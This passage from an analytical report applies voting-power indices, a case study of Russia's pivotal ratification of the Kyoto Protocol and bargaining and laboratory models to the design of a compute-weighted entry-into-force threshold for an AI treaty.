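| 60 | 22.3 | 0.97 | 17.7 | 0.77 |
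| 65 | 17.3 | 0.998 | 16.4 | 0.94 |

Raising the threshold spreads the index more evenly among states, and Le Tensorer and Merlin recommend it as one way to share power more equally. They also caution about blocking, and the columns on preventing action show how much it matters. At 65 percent, the United States is critical to nearly every combination that succeeds. Its index falls because other states become critical more often too. Every state becomes better able to block the treaty, which makes it harder to bring into force.

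Even with a value of 0.998, the United States has no veto, because the rest of the world holds 80.8 percent of emissions in this model and could meet a 65 percent threshold without it. But if states decide by coin toss, about half the world's emissions join on average, and the rare combinations that reach 65 percent almost always include the largest emitter. The figures are approximate because there are too many parties for an exact count. When the EU is treated as a single party, the method produces impossible American values above 1, which the study resets to 0.9999.

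The seven-state example behaves in the same way when the threshold rises from 80 to 91 percent. The American Banzhaf index drops from 57.8 to 30.3 percent, level with China's, although the United States keeps its veto. China also gains a veto, and the percentage of state combinations that succeed falls from 41 to 16.

Le Tensorer and Merlin also conclude that American influence is 2.5 times smaller in the worldwide model than under Kyoto, but their figures, 22.7 and 50.8, give a ratio of 2.2. More importantly, they compare the Banzhaf index across two rules, which Felsenthal and Machover warn against.

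### The objection that indices ignore preferences

None of these calculations accounts for what any government wants. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) consider this a fatal flaw. They argue that the indices either leave out the actors' policy preferences or include them by methods that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that no index can capture the strategy built into a procedure, such as who makes the proposal. *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), their follow-up, also disputes the assumption that all possible states of the world are equally likely.

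In the seven-state example, China's Banzhaf index at the 80 percent threshold is 13.3 percent, but its power in practice depends on whom the four small states follow. If they always follow the United States, the five together hold 84 points, so China and the EU have no power. If they always follow China, the five hold 22 points and can block the treaty, because the United States and the EU have only 78.

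Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reply that the indices are meant to ignore preferences. The indices measure the power that a rule, treated as an "empty shell", gives its members before anybody knows how they will vote. Governments and alliances change, so it would be a mistake to fit a constitution to the preferences of the moment. Felsenthal and Machover accept that actual power depends on preferences and diplomacy, and propose to study it by adding that information to the same model, with the power from the bare rule as a benchmark. Coleman took a similar view in 1968, writing that his analysis could not predict behaviour but was a useful input to predictions.

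Garrett and Tsebelis noted that four Mediterranean members of the EU would have a smaller combined Banzhaf index if they voted as a bloc, about 0.25 instead of 0.32, and asked why they would ever do so. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the index gives only relative shares. On the absolute measure, the bloc would have 0.355, while the four members' separate scores add up to 0.325. Even that sum has no clear meaning, because the members' chances of being decisive overlap.

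The same thing happens if the EU and the four small states form a bloc at 80 percent. Their combined index falls from 28.9 to 20 percent, but the bloc is decisive with a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the EU alone and 0.06 for a small state alone. China's probability also rises, from 0.19 to 0.25, while the American one falls from 0.81 to 0.75. In the Kyoto case, Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005), in *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, similarly found that the EU's decision to act as a single block counterbalanced American power, reducing the American index from 50.8 to 41.4 percent.

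Albert made the philosophical version of the objection, calling voting power analysis "measurement without theory" because it makes no empirical claims. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* replies that the same reasoning would let political scientists ignore probability theory too.

Power indices are useful for choosing a compute-weighted threshold because the clause may wait years for ratifications, under governments that nobody can foresee, and drafters need to know what the rule itself gives each state. But the figures below 1 assume that each state decides by an independent coin toss, and in a compute treaty the United States' decision would influence the others. The American veto does not depend on that assumption, and neither does the finding that other states have no power over a 50 or 67 percent threshold, so both results are safe to use. The difference between China's 13.3 and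 the EU's 11.1 does depend on it and is not a sound basis for a negotiating position.

### Which index fits ratification

Unlike a vote, ratification has no closing date, so a state that has not ratified has not necessarily refused and may join ten years later. The Shapley-Shubik index therefore describes ratification more closely than the Banzhaf index or Coleman's measures do. It assumes that every state eventually joins and identifies the one that carries the total over the threshold, as Hungary did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures treat the states' decisions as simultaneous, and Coleman deliberately counts each combination only once, whatever the order.

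Felsenthal and Machover would object to choosing the index for its model of voters joining in random order. They call that model highly unrealistic and justify the index by the mathematical conditions from which Shapley derived it. Shapley and Shubik themselves described the orderings as "just a convenient conceptual device". The criticism is fair for votes in a parliament, but states do ratify one after another, and in public, so others can check whether a government has kept a bargain. The index treats power as a share of a prize, which also fits if states can obtain money or exemptions for joining, although the main benefit of a safety treaty would reach states that stayed out too.

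The weak assumption in the Shapley-Shubik index is that every order of ratification is equally likely. Governments choose when to ratify, and their timing affects who is likely to be pivotal. If the United States ratifies first at an 80 percent threshold, the other six can follow in 720 orders. China is pivotal in 43 percent of them, the EU in 23 percent and each small state in 8 percent. If the United States ratifies last, it is always pivotal. Its Shapley-Shubik index of 68.1 percent is an average over all the positions in which it could ratify.

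Coleman's power to prevent action is the right measure of who can stop a treaty, since it identifies a veto exactly. The Shapley-Shubik index is better for measuring who is likely to bring it into force, as long as no state has joined or refused yet. After that, the index has to be recalculated for the remaining states. A state with 3 percent of compute is pivotal in only 156 of 5,040 possible orders of ratification, but in each of those its ratification is the last one the treaty needs to enter into force.

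## How Russia became decisive for the Kyoto Protocol and what it obtained

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a weighted entry-into-force condition can give one state bargaining power. Governments adopted the protocol in December 1997 to limit industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012. Before it could enter into force, Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 parties, including Annex I states that together accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

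Article 25 also fixed the shares on the day governments adopted the protocol, so nobody had to measure anything afterwards. The shares in the official table were:

| Party | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 |
| European Union, fifteen members | 24.2 |
| Russia | 17.4 |
| Japan | 8.5 |
| Canada | 3.3 |
| Poland | 3.0 |
| Australia | 2.1 |
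| Thirteen others together | 5.3 |

The EU figure is the sum of the table's entries for the states that were members at the time. Under Article 25, the EU's own ratification did not count in addition to theirs.

Russia's share was large, at 17.4 percent, because it was measured against the emissions of industrialised countries alone, and in 1990, before much of Russia's Soviet-era industry collapsed. *The Kyoto Protocol*, McLean and Stone's political science study of who ratified and on what terms, mistakenly describes the figure as Russia's share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2003, Russia emitted only 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, according to World Bank figures cited in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, by the lawyers Douma and Ratsiborinskaya.

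### Blocking power before and after the American exit

With a threshold of 55 percent, a state needed more than 45 percent of Annex I emissions to have a veto. The United States held 36.1 percent and Russia 17.4 percent, so neither had a veto when governments adopted the protocol. Together they held 53.5 percent and could have blocked its entry into force. The United States and Japan together fell a third of a percentage point short of a veto. Russia also scored low on the power indices, at about 9 percent of the total.

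In March 2001, the new administration of George W. Bush rejected the protocol. President Clinton had never sent it to the Senate, which was already on record against such a treaty. The remaining states could still meet the threshold, but only if those that stayed out held no more than another 100 − 36.1 − 55, or 8.9, percentage points. Any state with a larger share than that therefore had a veto.

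The American exit gave Russia a veto, although neither Russia's share of emissions nor the treaty's text had changed. The treaty could lose up to 45 percentage points of emissions and still enter into force, and the exit used up most of that margin. The remaining states had to supply 55 of the 63.9 points that were left, which made the condition as strict for them as an 86 percent threshold. They could lose only 8.9 points, and Russia had nearly twice that. The EU also had a veto if its members acted together, while Japan fell just short of one and would have needed a partner such as Australia.

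The other states would still have depended on Russia if the threshold had been slightly different. Without the United States and Russia, the Annex I states held 46.5 percent, so after the American exit Russia would have had a veto at any threshold above 46.5 percent. Above 63.9 percent, the American exit alone would have prevented the treaty from entering into force.

More recent data would probably not have removed Russia's veto either. Russia's emissions in 1999 were 38 percent below their 1990 level, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya. If its carbon dioxide had fallen by that much and every other country's had stayed the same, Russia's share would have been about 12 percent. Without the United States, the treaty could have lost only about 6 more percentage points and still entered into force, so Russia could still have blocked it.

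### Forty-four percent and a single missing ratification

At the end of March 2001, Romania was the only Annex I state that had ratified. The United Nations record of ratification dates and the official shares together show how the total grew after that.

| Date | Latest Annex I states to ratify | Running total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland | 2.5 |
| 31 May 2002 | The fifteen EU members and Slovakia | 27.4 |
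| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 |
| 19 December 2002 | Poland, Canada and New Zealand, within a week | 44.1 |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 |

Iceland met the headcount condition when it became the fifty-fifth party to ratify. Only three of the 55 were Annex I states, and together they accounted for 2.5 percent of the emissions that counted. The headcount condition therefore neither slowed the treaty nor reduced Russia's influence over it.

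For sixteen months after July 2003, the total stayed 10.6 points below the threshold. Of the states in the official table, only the United States, Russia, Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco had not ratified, and the last three together accounted for 2.1 points. With the United States unwilling to ratify, only Russia could close the gap.

Ukraine ratified in April 2004, but its emissions did not count because it was missing from the table. Including them would have brought the total to only about 47 percent, based on Le Tensorer and Merlin's figure.

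The EU had held a veto too, but it gave that up by ratifying in May 2002. By then it had obtained little more from Moscow than a joint statement of October 2001, in which the two sides said they would work towards early ratification. The weighted condition protected EU members from having any obligations until Russia joined, but the EU still had to offer Russia something in return for ratifying, because it wanted the treaty in force and had no ratification of its own left to withhold.

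The Russian government attached a declaration to its ratification listing several factors it had taken into account, including that "the Protocol can enter into force only if the Russian Federation ratifies it."

### The surplus allowances of 1997

Russia's most valuable gain on paper came before it had a veto. Its target for 2008 to 2012 was to emit no more than it had in 1990, but its emissions had already fallen by about 30 percent by 2000. Countries could sell unused allowances, so Russia could expect to earn money without reducing its emissions further. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because buying it would not reduce anybody's emissions.

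McLean and Stone estimate that the 1997 terms allowed Russia to emit about 520 megatons more carbon dioxide in 2010 than it otherwise would have. Russia and Ukraine had insisted on 1990 as the base year, according to *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007), which draws on fourteen interviews in Moscow and Washington.

Russia had no veto of its own in 1997, so its surplus cannot have been a reward for one. The clause may still have affected the terms. McLean and Stone find that countries with more land received more lenient limits, and suggest this was because the agreement had been designed to require their participation. Russia and the United States together could already have blocked the protocol, and negotiators may have wanted to keep both in it.

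The American exit gave Russia its veto but removed the country that would have been the largest buyer of allowances. Henry and Sundstrom report that estimates from 2001 put Russia's possible income from sales at between 4 and 35 billion dollars a year. By 2004, a consultancy's estimate was between 150 million and 2 billion.

### The forest allowance of 2001

Russia's first gain from its veto came in November 2001, at the UN climate conference in Marrakesh. Governments there agreed how much of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests, known as "sinks", countries could count towards their targets. The conference decision, UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), sets a cap for each country. Russia's is listed as 17.63 megatons of carbon a year, but a footnote replaces this with 33 under a companion decision about Russia alone.

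Drafts of the companion decision show that the figure changed late. The version of UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) dated 9 November gives Russia 25 megatons a year, and a version with the same document number dated the next day gives it 33. Both describe the change as correcting an error in an earlier text.

Two different corrections in two days suggest that the "error" was actually a concession. However, neither draft explains the figures, and Russia had made a submission about its entry that may have contained better forest data.

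The increase was 15.4 megatons of carbon a year (about 56 megatons of carbon dioxide), or 2.4 percent of Russia's 1990 emissions. The full 33 megatons equal 5 percent of those emissions, which agrees with McLean and Stone's statement that Marrakesh raised Russia's effective target to 105 percent of its 1990 level.

Japan and Canada also did well. Japan received 13 megatons and Canada 12, each more than the remaining 33 countries combined. Together they held 11.9 percent of Annex I emissions, so they could also have blocked the protocol after the American exit. Their forests alone may not explain their allowances. McLean and Stone found no relation between the area of a country's forests and the generosity of its overall terms, which surprised them because protecting forests was a main justification for the credits.

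The concession was probably worth less to Russia than its size suggests. Japan and Canada could use forest credits to meet their targets, but Russia was going to meet its target anyway. The larger allowance mostly gave Russia more to sell in a market that had just lost its biggest buyer.

### The trade agreement of May 2004

Russia had been negotiating for years to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). McLean and Stone write that the EU could block Russia's entry indefinitely under WTO rules. Russia, in turn, could hold up the Kyoto Protocol, which the EU wanted to bring into force.

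The main dispute was over natural gas. Russia sold gas to its own industry for about a quarter of what it charged European customers, and the EU regarded this as an unfair subsidy to Russian producers of goods such as metals and chemicals. In October 2003, the EU set six conditions for Russia's entry into the WTO, all about opening its energy market, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*.

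People on both sides discussed an exchange well before it happened. On 28 January 2004, Günter Verheugen, a member of the European Commission, told the German parliament's committee on EU affairs that there were signs Russia wanted to link the trade negotiations politically with ratification of the protocol. He said Russia saw this as a package more than a formal condition and seemed to be trying to get easier WTO entry terms by ratifying.

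In April, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, proposed much the same exchange, except that Russia would also accept higher gas prices. In May, Russia's envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, said ratification depended on whether Russia's interests were satisfied in other areas, such as the WTO.

The EU and Russia signed their trade agreement at a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004. According to the European Commission's announcement, which a Dutch site published as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO*, Russia would raise the price of gas for industrial users from 27–28 dollars per thousand cubic metres to 37–42 dollars by 2006 and 49–57 dollars by 2010. By 2013, it would also replace its charges on EU airlines flying over Siberia with a system that reflected actual costs.

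At the summit, Putin said the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol." He promised to speed up ratification. He also said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. Despite his obvious hint of a link, the denial could be literally true if there was no written bargain, which is how Verheugen had described Russia's approach in January.

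How much the EU gave up is less clear. The Economist (2004) called the agreement a big win for Russia because the EU had originally wanted domestic prices to match export prices of over 100 dollars. Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) also concluded that the EU had failed to get what it wanted on energy but got the promise on Kyoto.

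Shortly before the summit, however, the EU was asking for less than export prices. A spokeswoman for its trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, said it wanted prices that at least covered production costs and a minimum profit, according to European Sources Online. The Commission said the agreed prices would do that and also pay for new gas fields. If the spokeswoman described the EU's real position, Russia had already won most of the argument before the summit, and it is hard to tell whether Kyoto was the reason.

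An agreement also seemed close already. Russia's chief trade negotiator, Maxim Medvedkov, said in early April that he expected an informal agreement on gas by the end of May, according to The Daily Star's *Russia close to resolving key WTO dispute with EU* (2004). The Commission noted that the price increases were in line with Russia's own energy strategy, so Russia was promising something it already planned to do. Kyoto may have brought the agreement forward or softened the gas terms, but the evidence doesn't show that the agreement depended on it.

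### From the promise to entry into force

The EU delivered its side of the deal first and received only a promise in return. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) reported that Putin said he could not guarantee ratification. Vadim Novikov, an economist at a Moscow institute, told VOA he was surprised that Russia did not have to agree to ratify immediately.

Four months later, Putin and his cabinet decided in favour. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved ratification on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house followed five days later. Russia formally notified the United Nations on 18 November, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

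Russia had some reason besides its reputation to keep its word. It still had to negotiate with the United States, China and other members before it could join the WTO, and EU support would remain useful throughout. A state that receives everything it wants before ratifying would have less reason to follow through.

### Why Russia ratified

Russia's delay is harder to explain than its decision to join. The protocol required no cuts from Russia and offered it at least some income. At the Johannesburg summit in September 2002, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov announced that Russia would ratify in the very near future, but ratification took another two years.

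Henry and Sundstrom explain the delay mainly by what Putin could obtain elsewhere. He kept other governments guessing about ratification so that they would offer inducements, while hoping to present Russia as a cooperative partner. Several people they interviewed believed he wanted to show unity with Europe. Shortly before ratification, the economy minister, German Gref, described it as mainly a gesture to improve Russia's image. But Henry and Sundstrom argue that Putin would have ratified much earlier if image had been his main motive. They therefore treat image as a reason to join eventually and the WTO as the reason for the timing.

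Their strongest evidence of a link is the account of Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense. He told them that his organisation had acted as a go-between and suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-level gas prices. This is one participant's recollection and it flatters his own organisation, but it matches the terms of the agreement and Verheugen's testimony.

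Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think Russia's hostility to the protocol was very probably part of a strategy. The main public opponent was Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, who claimed that every 1 percent of economic growth would bring 2 percent more carbon dioxide and that Kyoto would doom Russia to poverty. Between 1998 and 2003, however, Russia's economy grew by 30 percent while its emissions grew much more slowly.

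Economists at Environmental Defense calculated that Russia would reach only 86 percent of its permitted emissions even if its economy doubled by 2012. If the Russian government believed its own economists, it would have had little reason to hesitate over cost.

Illarionov was probably sincere, because he went on attacking the protocol after Russia had decided to ratify. By contrast, ministries that had argued both sides became almost unanimous in favour once Putin announced his decision, according to Henry and Sundstrom. Putin could easily have used Illarionov's sincere opposition in bargaining, by letting him speak for as long as the uncertainty was useful. Putin may also have wanted time to check whether Illarionov was right, as Aleksei Kokorin, the head of climate work at WWF Russia, believed. The published record doesn't distinguish between these motives.

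### What the regressions can and cannot show

McLean and Stone tested the general claim that governments facing strong opposition to ratification at home get better terms abroad. They compared it with their own explanation, which is that European countries gave up some freedom of action so that the EU could bargain for all of them, and that the EU then used membership and other rewards to bring in outsiders.

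The first model estimated how quickly countries ratified between 1997 and 2003, based on each country's politics, its economy and the terms it had received. More generous emission limits did not make ratification faster. At any given time, an EU member that had not yet ratified was nearly three times as likely to do so as a comparable outsider. Among countries with Kyoto limits, EU members were 36 times as likely to ratify as outsiders, and countries applying to join the EU were about 22 times as likely. In this smaller group, parliamentary systems also ratified sooner and right-wing governments later.

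They then modelled each country's terms, measured as its emissions limit against its projected emissions in 2010. A country's expected difficulty in ratifying made no difference to its terms. Countries applying to join the EU accepted limits about 300 megatons tighter than the model would otherwise predict.

The timing result supports the claim about the EU, but the figure of 36 is less impressive than it looks. All fifteen EU members ratified on 31 May 2002 by agreement, so their ratifications are closer to one decision than to fifteen.

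The result on the applicants' limits is less well supported. Every applicant with a Kyoto limit was post-communist, and the model includes a separate bonus of about 350 megatons for post-communist countries, which more than cancels the applicants' 300 megatons. The only other post-communist countries with limits were Russia, Ukraine and Croatia. The result therefore depends on comparing the applicants with two or three countries, and Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses for reasons unrelated to the EU.

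Neither model tests whether a pivotal state can obtain concessions. The timing data stop in 2003, before Russia ratified. The test relating expected ratification to treaty terms covers 133 countries, most of which had no emission limit to bargain over. An average over many countries without a veto is weak evidence about what Russia could obtain with its blocking power. The measure of terms also excludes gas prices and WTO membership.

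One version of the second model includes a separate term for Russia, which measures how far its limit departs from the pattern of the other countries. Russia's limit was about 368 megatons more generous than predicted after Kyoto and 394 after Marrakesh. This suggests that over 90 percent of its exceptional treatment on emissions predates its veto. With the veto, Russia gained a modest increase in its forest allowance and the WTO agreement, which was unrelated to emissions limits.

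McLean and Stone reach much the same view as Henry and Sundstrom: Russia bargained for high stakes, and the EU offered "a surprisingly frank quid pro quo" on the WTO. They also show that Russia's leverage did not come from difficulty getting the treaty through parliament. Putin's party controlled the Duma, and nobody could seriously doubt that it would ratify if he asked. The Russian case suggests that a government can bargain well without a reluctant parliament if other governments believe it might refuse to ratify, a doubt Putin could create by himself.

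Poland, like Russia, had surplus allowances that it hoped to sell, but it had no leverage from withholding ratification. It held 3 percent of emissions, far too little to block the protocol, and it badly wanted to join the EU. It ratified in December 2002. The European Commission later made it cut its planned emission allowances for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 percent before approving them.

### What Russia paid and what it did not get

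Ratification required very little of Russia. In 2007 the government still expected emissions at the end of 2012 to be about 25 percent below their 1990 level. Russia's main new duties were to keep proper records of its emissions and report them. The commitment on gas prices was more demanding. McLean and Stone note that raising gas prices to world levels would have cut Russia's emissions by much more than joining the protocol did.

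The reward Putin had wanted most, membership of the World Trade Organization, came more than eight years after the summit. The summit agreement removed the EU's objections, but Russia still needed agreements with other members, including the United States and China. Putin had hoped to settle the terms of entry by the end of 2004, and even Lamy thought membership was unlikely before 2006. Russia joined in August 2012.

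Russia's final terms were not bad. It had to introduce market prices for gas sold to industry, but could do so gradually and keep regulating household prices, The Moscow Times (2011) reported. The delay in its accession to the WTO still shows a weakness in trading ratification for concessions from a single party. The EU could drop its own objections, but it could not deliver the membership Russia mainly wanted.

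Income from Kyoto itself was also slow to arrive. In June 2005, Denmark agreed to invest 20 million euros in modernising two Russian power plants in return for emission credits. But Russia did not adopt the rules for approving such projects until May 2007, about two years later than planned. Henry and Sundstrom link the slow start to how Russia had decided to ratify. Putin had made the decision almost alone, for foreign policy reasons, and the ministries that had to carry it out had little interest in doing so.

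Russia lost its veto once the protocol entered into force. The 55 percent condition had no further effect, and a Russian withdrawal would not have reversed the entry into force. Russia kept some bargaining power by stating in its declaration that it would decide later whether to accept any limits after 2012. It eventually refused them and confirmed that decision at the UN climate talks in December 2012, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Confirms Emissions Goal at Doha Talks*. In return for what it gave Russia, the EU therefore got a treaty in force and one period of commitments that required no cuts from Russia.

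### Where the comparison with compute stops

Russia became decisive only because Kyoto could enter into force without the United States. In the seven-state example, a compute treaty could not do so at any threshold above 28 percent, so at 50, 67 or 80 percent no state would become decisive as Russia did if the United States left.

A threshold low enough to survive an American exit would produce a much weaker treaty than Kyoto. Even if all six other parties joined, the treaty would cover only 28 percent of the world's compute. When Kyoto entered into force without the United States, it covered 61.8 percent of the emissions that Article 25 counted. With a threshold of 25 percent, the six could lose only 3 percentage points, so China and the EU would each have a veto.

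The closest parallel to Russia in a compute treaty arises when China refuses to join and the United States joins. Suppose the treaty needs ratifiers with 85 percent of compute to enter into force. It can then do without countries holding up to 15 percent, and China holds 10 percent. China's refusal therefore gives the EU, with 6 percent, a veto it did not have before, just as the American refusal gave Russia one in 2001. The EU would be negotiating with an American government that wanted the treaty in force and had probably already ratified it, as the EU had ratified Kyoto in 2002. At a threshold of 80 percent, China's refusal alone would not give the EU a veto.

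## How a veto is turned into concessions

Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol cost Russia almost nothing, but the EU still had to offer it something to ratify. Game theorists estimate what a state in that position can expect by treating the treaty as a gain that exists only if the states needed for entry into force ratify, then asking how those states would divide it. The gain from an AI treaty is mostly lower risk, which states can't divide among themselves, but they can shift the net benefits through money, exemptions or favours in other negotiations.

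### The core and the Shapley value

The core of a cooperative game is the set of divisions of the gain that no group of players can improve on by itself. In the seven-state example with a threshold of 80 percent, giving the United States 95 percent of the gain and China 5 percent is outside the core. The United States and the other five parties hold 90 percent of compute, so they can bring the treaty into force without China and share its 5 percent of the gain among themselves.

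In the core, a state without a veto receives no payment, because the others can meet the threshold without it and keep what it would have received. They cannot do this to a veto state, because the treaty cannot enter into force without it. The veto states therefore receive the whole gain, but the core does not determine how they split it.

The Shapley value instead gives each state the amount it adds to the gain, averaged over every order in which the states could join. When the gain is all or nothing, as it is here, each state's share of it equals its Shapley-Shubik index.

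| Threshold (percent) | Core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 67 | United States 100 | United States 100 |
| 80 | United States 100 | United States 68.1, China 11.4, EU 8.1, each small state 3.1 |
| 91 | United States and China share 100 in any proportion | United States and China 38.6 each, EU 8.6, each small state 3.6 |

At an 80 percent threshold, the other six parties get nearly a third of the gain under the Shapley value and nothing in the core. The core reflects the United States' ability to play its possible partners off against each other until none of them can demand anything, while the Shapley value leaves that competition out. Neither is a forecast, and the actual split would depend on whether the six held together. If they agreed to ratify only as a group, their 28 percent of compute would give them a second veto, and the core would then allow any split between them and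 the United States.

When no state has a veto, the core is empty, because for any proposed division some group could do better. This was true of Kyoto in 1997. After the United States withdrew, the core would have given everything to Russia and the EU, the two parties with a veto. Once the EU had ratified, it would have given everything to Russia alone.

Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, reaches the same result as the core using noncooperative bargaining theory, which specifies the moves each player can make. He finds that committee members without a veto earn zero in every equilibrium, meaning they get no reward for joining. A state that can win no concessions may still be glad to see others ratify an AI treaty, because it would benefit even from outside if the treaty made AI systems safer.

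In the experiments in *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010), groups with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than groups without one, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players. Winter's theory does not predict the extra delay. A dissertation on the same kind of committee, summarised in *Dissertation abstract*, compares "urgent" committees, where the money shrank by 50 percent if a proposal failed, with others where it shrank by 5 percent. Delay matters for a treaty because none of its rules apply until it enters into force.

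### When the threat to stay out is credible

A state wins no concessions with its veto if everyone expects it to ratify anyway. An example with invented numbers shows when they would expect this. Suppose the treaty needs ratification by states with 80 percent of compute, and every state except the United States has ratified. The treaty ends on a fixed date ten years away, so each year of delay leaves one year less of it in force. While it is in force, the United States gains 10 a year after the cost of restraining its own companies, and the other states together gain 50 a year. The United States demands a single payment of 60.

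Each year of deadlock costs the United States 10 and the others 50. The United States could wait almost six years before the delay cost it more than the payment is worth, while the others would lose more than 60 in under fifteen months. Both sides can calculate this, so the others should pay at once.

The result changes if any of three conditions changes:

- The pivotal state must gain less from the treaty than the others do. If the United States gained 50 a year and the others 10, it would be the first to give way, and it might even have to pay them.
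- It must be able to wait. Suppose the American president wants the treaty in force within a year, before an election, and would ratify for nothing at the last moment. The others lose only 50 by waiting, so they should refuse to pay 60.
- The others must have no good alternative without it. If they could make a separate treaty worth 45 a year to them, they would gain 450 over ten years without the United States and 500 with it, and would never pay more than 50.

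Russia met all three conditions in 2004. It had little to lose by waiting except income from selling allowances, the EU badly wanted the protocol, and without the United States the protocol could not enter into force unless Russia ratified it.

The United States would probably meet the third condition in an AI treaty, because a treaty without it would cover only 28 percent of compute. It might meet the first, since most of the chips the treaty would restrain are American. But American gains from a safety treaty may not be small. A US government alarmed about its own companies' systems would lose as much as anyone by waiting, so its threat to stay out would be weak.

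### Why a replaceable state gets little

The state that completes the threshold is in a strong position only if no other state or group of states could have done so. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and the United States has ratified but needs another 8 points, which either China or the EU with one small state can supply. If China would lose 12 units by joining, it cannot accept concessions worth less than that. If the EU and the small state would lose only 8 between them, they can ask for almost 12, and China gets nothing. If the EU and two of the small states had already refused for good, only China could close the gap, and it could ask for nearly everything the treaty was worth to the United States.

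That suggests waiting until rivals have dropped out. McEvoy's *Not it* starts from a theory that implies the opposite. When a group needs only some of its members to contribute, each should try to be among the first to opt out, so that those still undecided have to contribute. Being the last undecided state is a burden if nobody can compensate it for joining, but it gives the state bargaining power if others can.

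Several late deciders can also defeat a treaty by together demanding more than the gain it offers. If the threshold is 80 percent and China, the EU and one small state have refused, the United States needs all three remaining small states. If each of them demands half of the gain, the demands add up to one and a half times the gain, and the treaty fails even though all of them would have benefited.

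### Models of minimum participation

Governments write thresholds into treaties despite these risks partly because a threshold discourages free-riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining oneself. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that choose the minimum level of participation themselves. In the model, some of the countries form a treaty, and the minimum keeps it stable.

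Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, give arithmetic that explains why. Each player starts with w points and can put them in a common fund, which pays every player a points for each point in it. Since a is below 1, no player gains by contributing alone. Players can also form an organisation that makes its members contribute everything. It costs c in total, and its s members share that cost equally. Membership beats having no organisation if

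a·s·w − c/s > w

With w = 20, c = 2 and a = 0.4, two members would end up with 15 points each, less than the 20 they started with. Three members would have 23.3 each, so three is the smallest group worth forming. In a game of four, the player left outside keeps 20 points and collects 24 from the fund, for a total of 44.

If all four join, each gets 31.5, but any of them could get 44 by leaving if the other three carried on. When exactly three have joined, the organisation collapses if one leaves, and that member's payoff returns to 20. In theory, then, the group of three is the stable one, because every member is critical to it.

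The players in this model are identical, but under a compute-weighted threshold they differ greatly. At 50 or 67 percent, the threshold deters only the United States from free-riding, because any other state can stay out without putting the treaty at risk. At 80 percent, the United States and China are both critical if only they ratify, but if the EU and one small state also join, China could drop out before entry into force and the treaty would still take effect.

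*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993), a study of minimum participation for a treaty on greenhouse gases, found that the best level of ratification changes fairly little with circumstances and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second finding helps little with compute. More than 150 countries could take part, but one of them holds 72 percent of the compute, and adding countries with hardly any chips leaves the treaty just as dependent on it.

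### What happened in the laboratory

Kosfeld and colleagues tested their model on 164 people in Amsterdam, 88 of whom could form organisations. Participants played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round they said whether they wanted to join an organisation. Those who did saw how many had volunteered, then voted on whether to form it, and a single no vote blocked it. An organisation needed at least three members to be worthwhile in the version where a was 0.4, and at least two in the version where a was 0.65.

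Groups formed an organisation 43 percent of the time in the first version and 61 percent in the second. All four players belonged to 83 percent of these organisations in the first version and 68 percent in the second. When three players volunteered in the first version, they went ahead only 23 percent of the time, although each would have gained 3.3 points. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent in the last five rounds.

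Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unfairness. A member of a three-player organisation gains 3.3 points but ends up 20.7 behind the free-rider. Members will vote no if being one point behind bothers them more than losing about a sixth of a point of their own. In the second version, the gap is the same but the gain is 18.3 points, so a member who refuses gives up much more. Groups there accepted smaller organisations more often, but still less than 40% of the time.

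Being able to organise still helped. In the first version, the average contribution was 10.6 points out of 20 in groups that could organise and 5.0 in groups that could not. In the second, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested a rule closer to an entry-into-force clause. Their 72 participants, in fixed groups of six, first voted on the minimum number of members and then decided one by one whether to join, watching the count change on screen. Joining cost a player all 10 of their starting points. In half of the groups, each member added about 4.5 points to everybody's payoff, so it was best for all six to join. In the other half, only the first three members did, so three were enough.

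| | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which some coalition formed | 85 percent | 47.5 percent |
| Most common minimum chosen | Six, in 72 percent of rounds | Three, in 49 percent of rounds |
| Success when the group chose that minimum | 95 percent | 47.5 percent |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5 percent | 68.7 percent |

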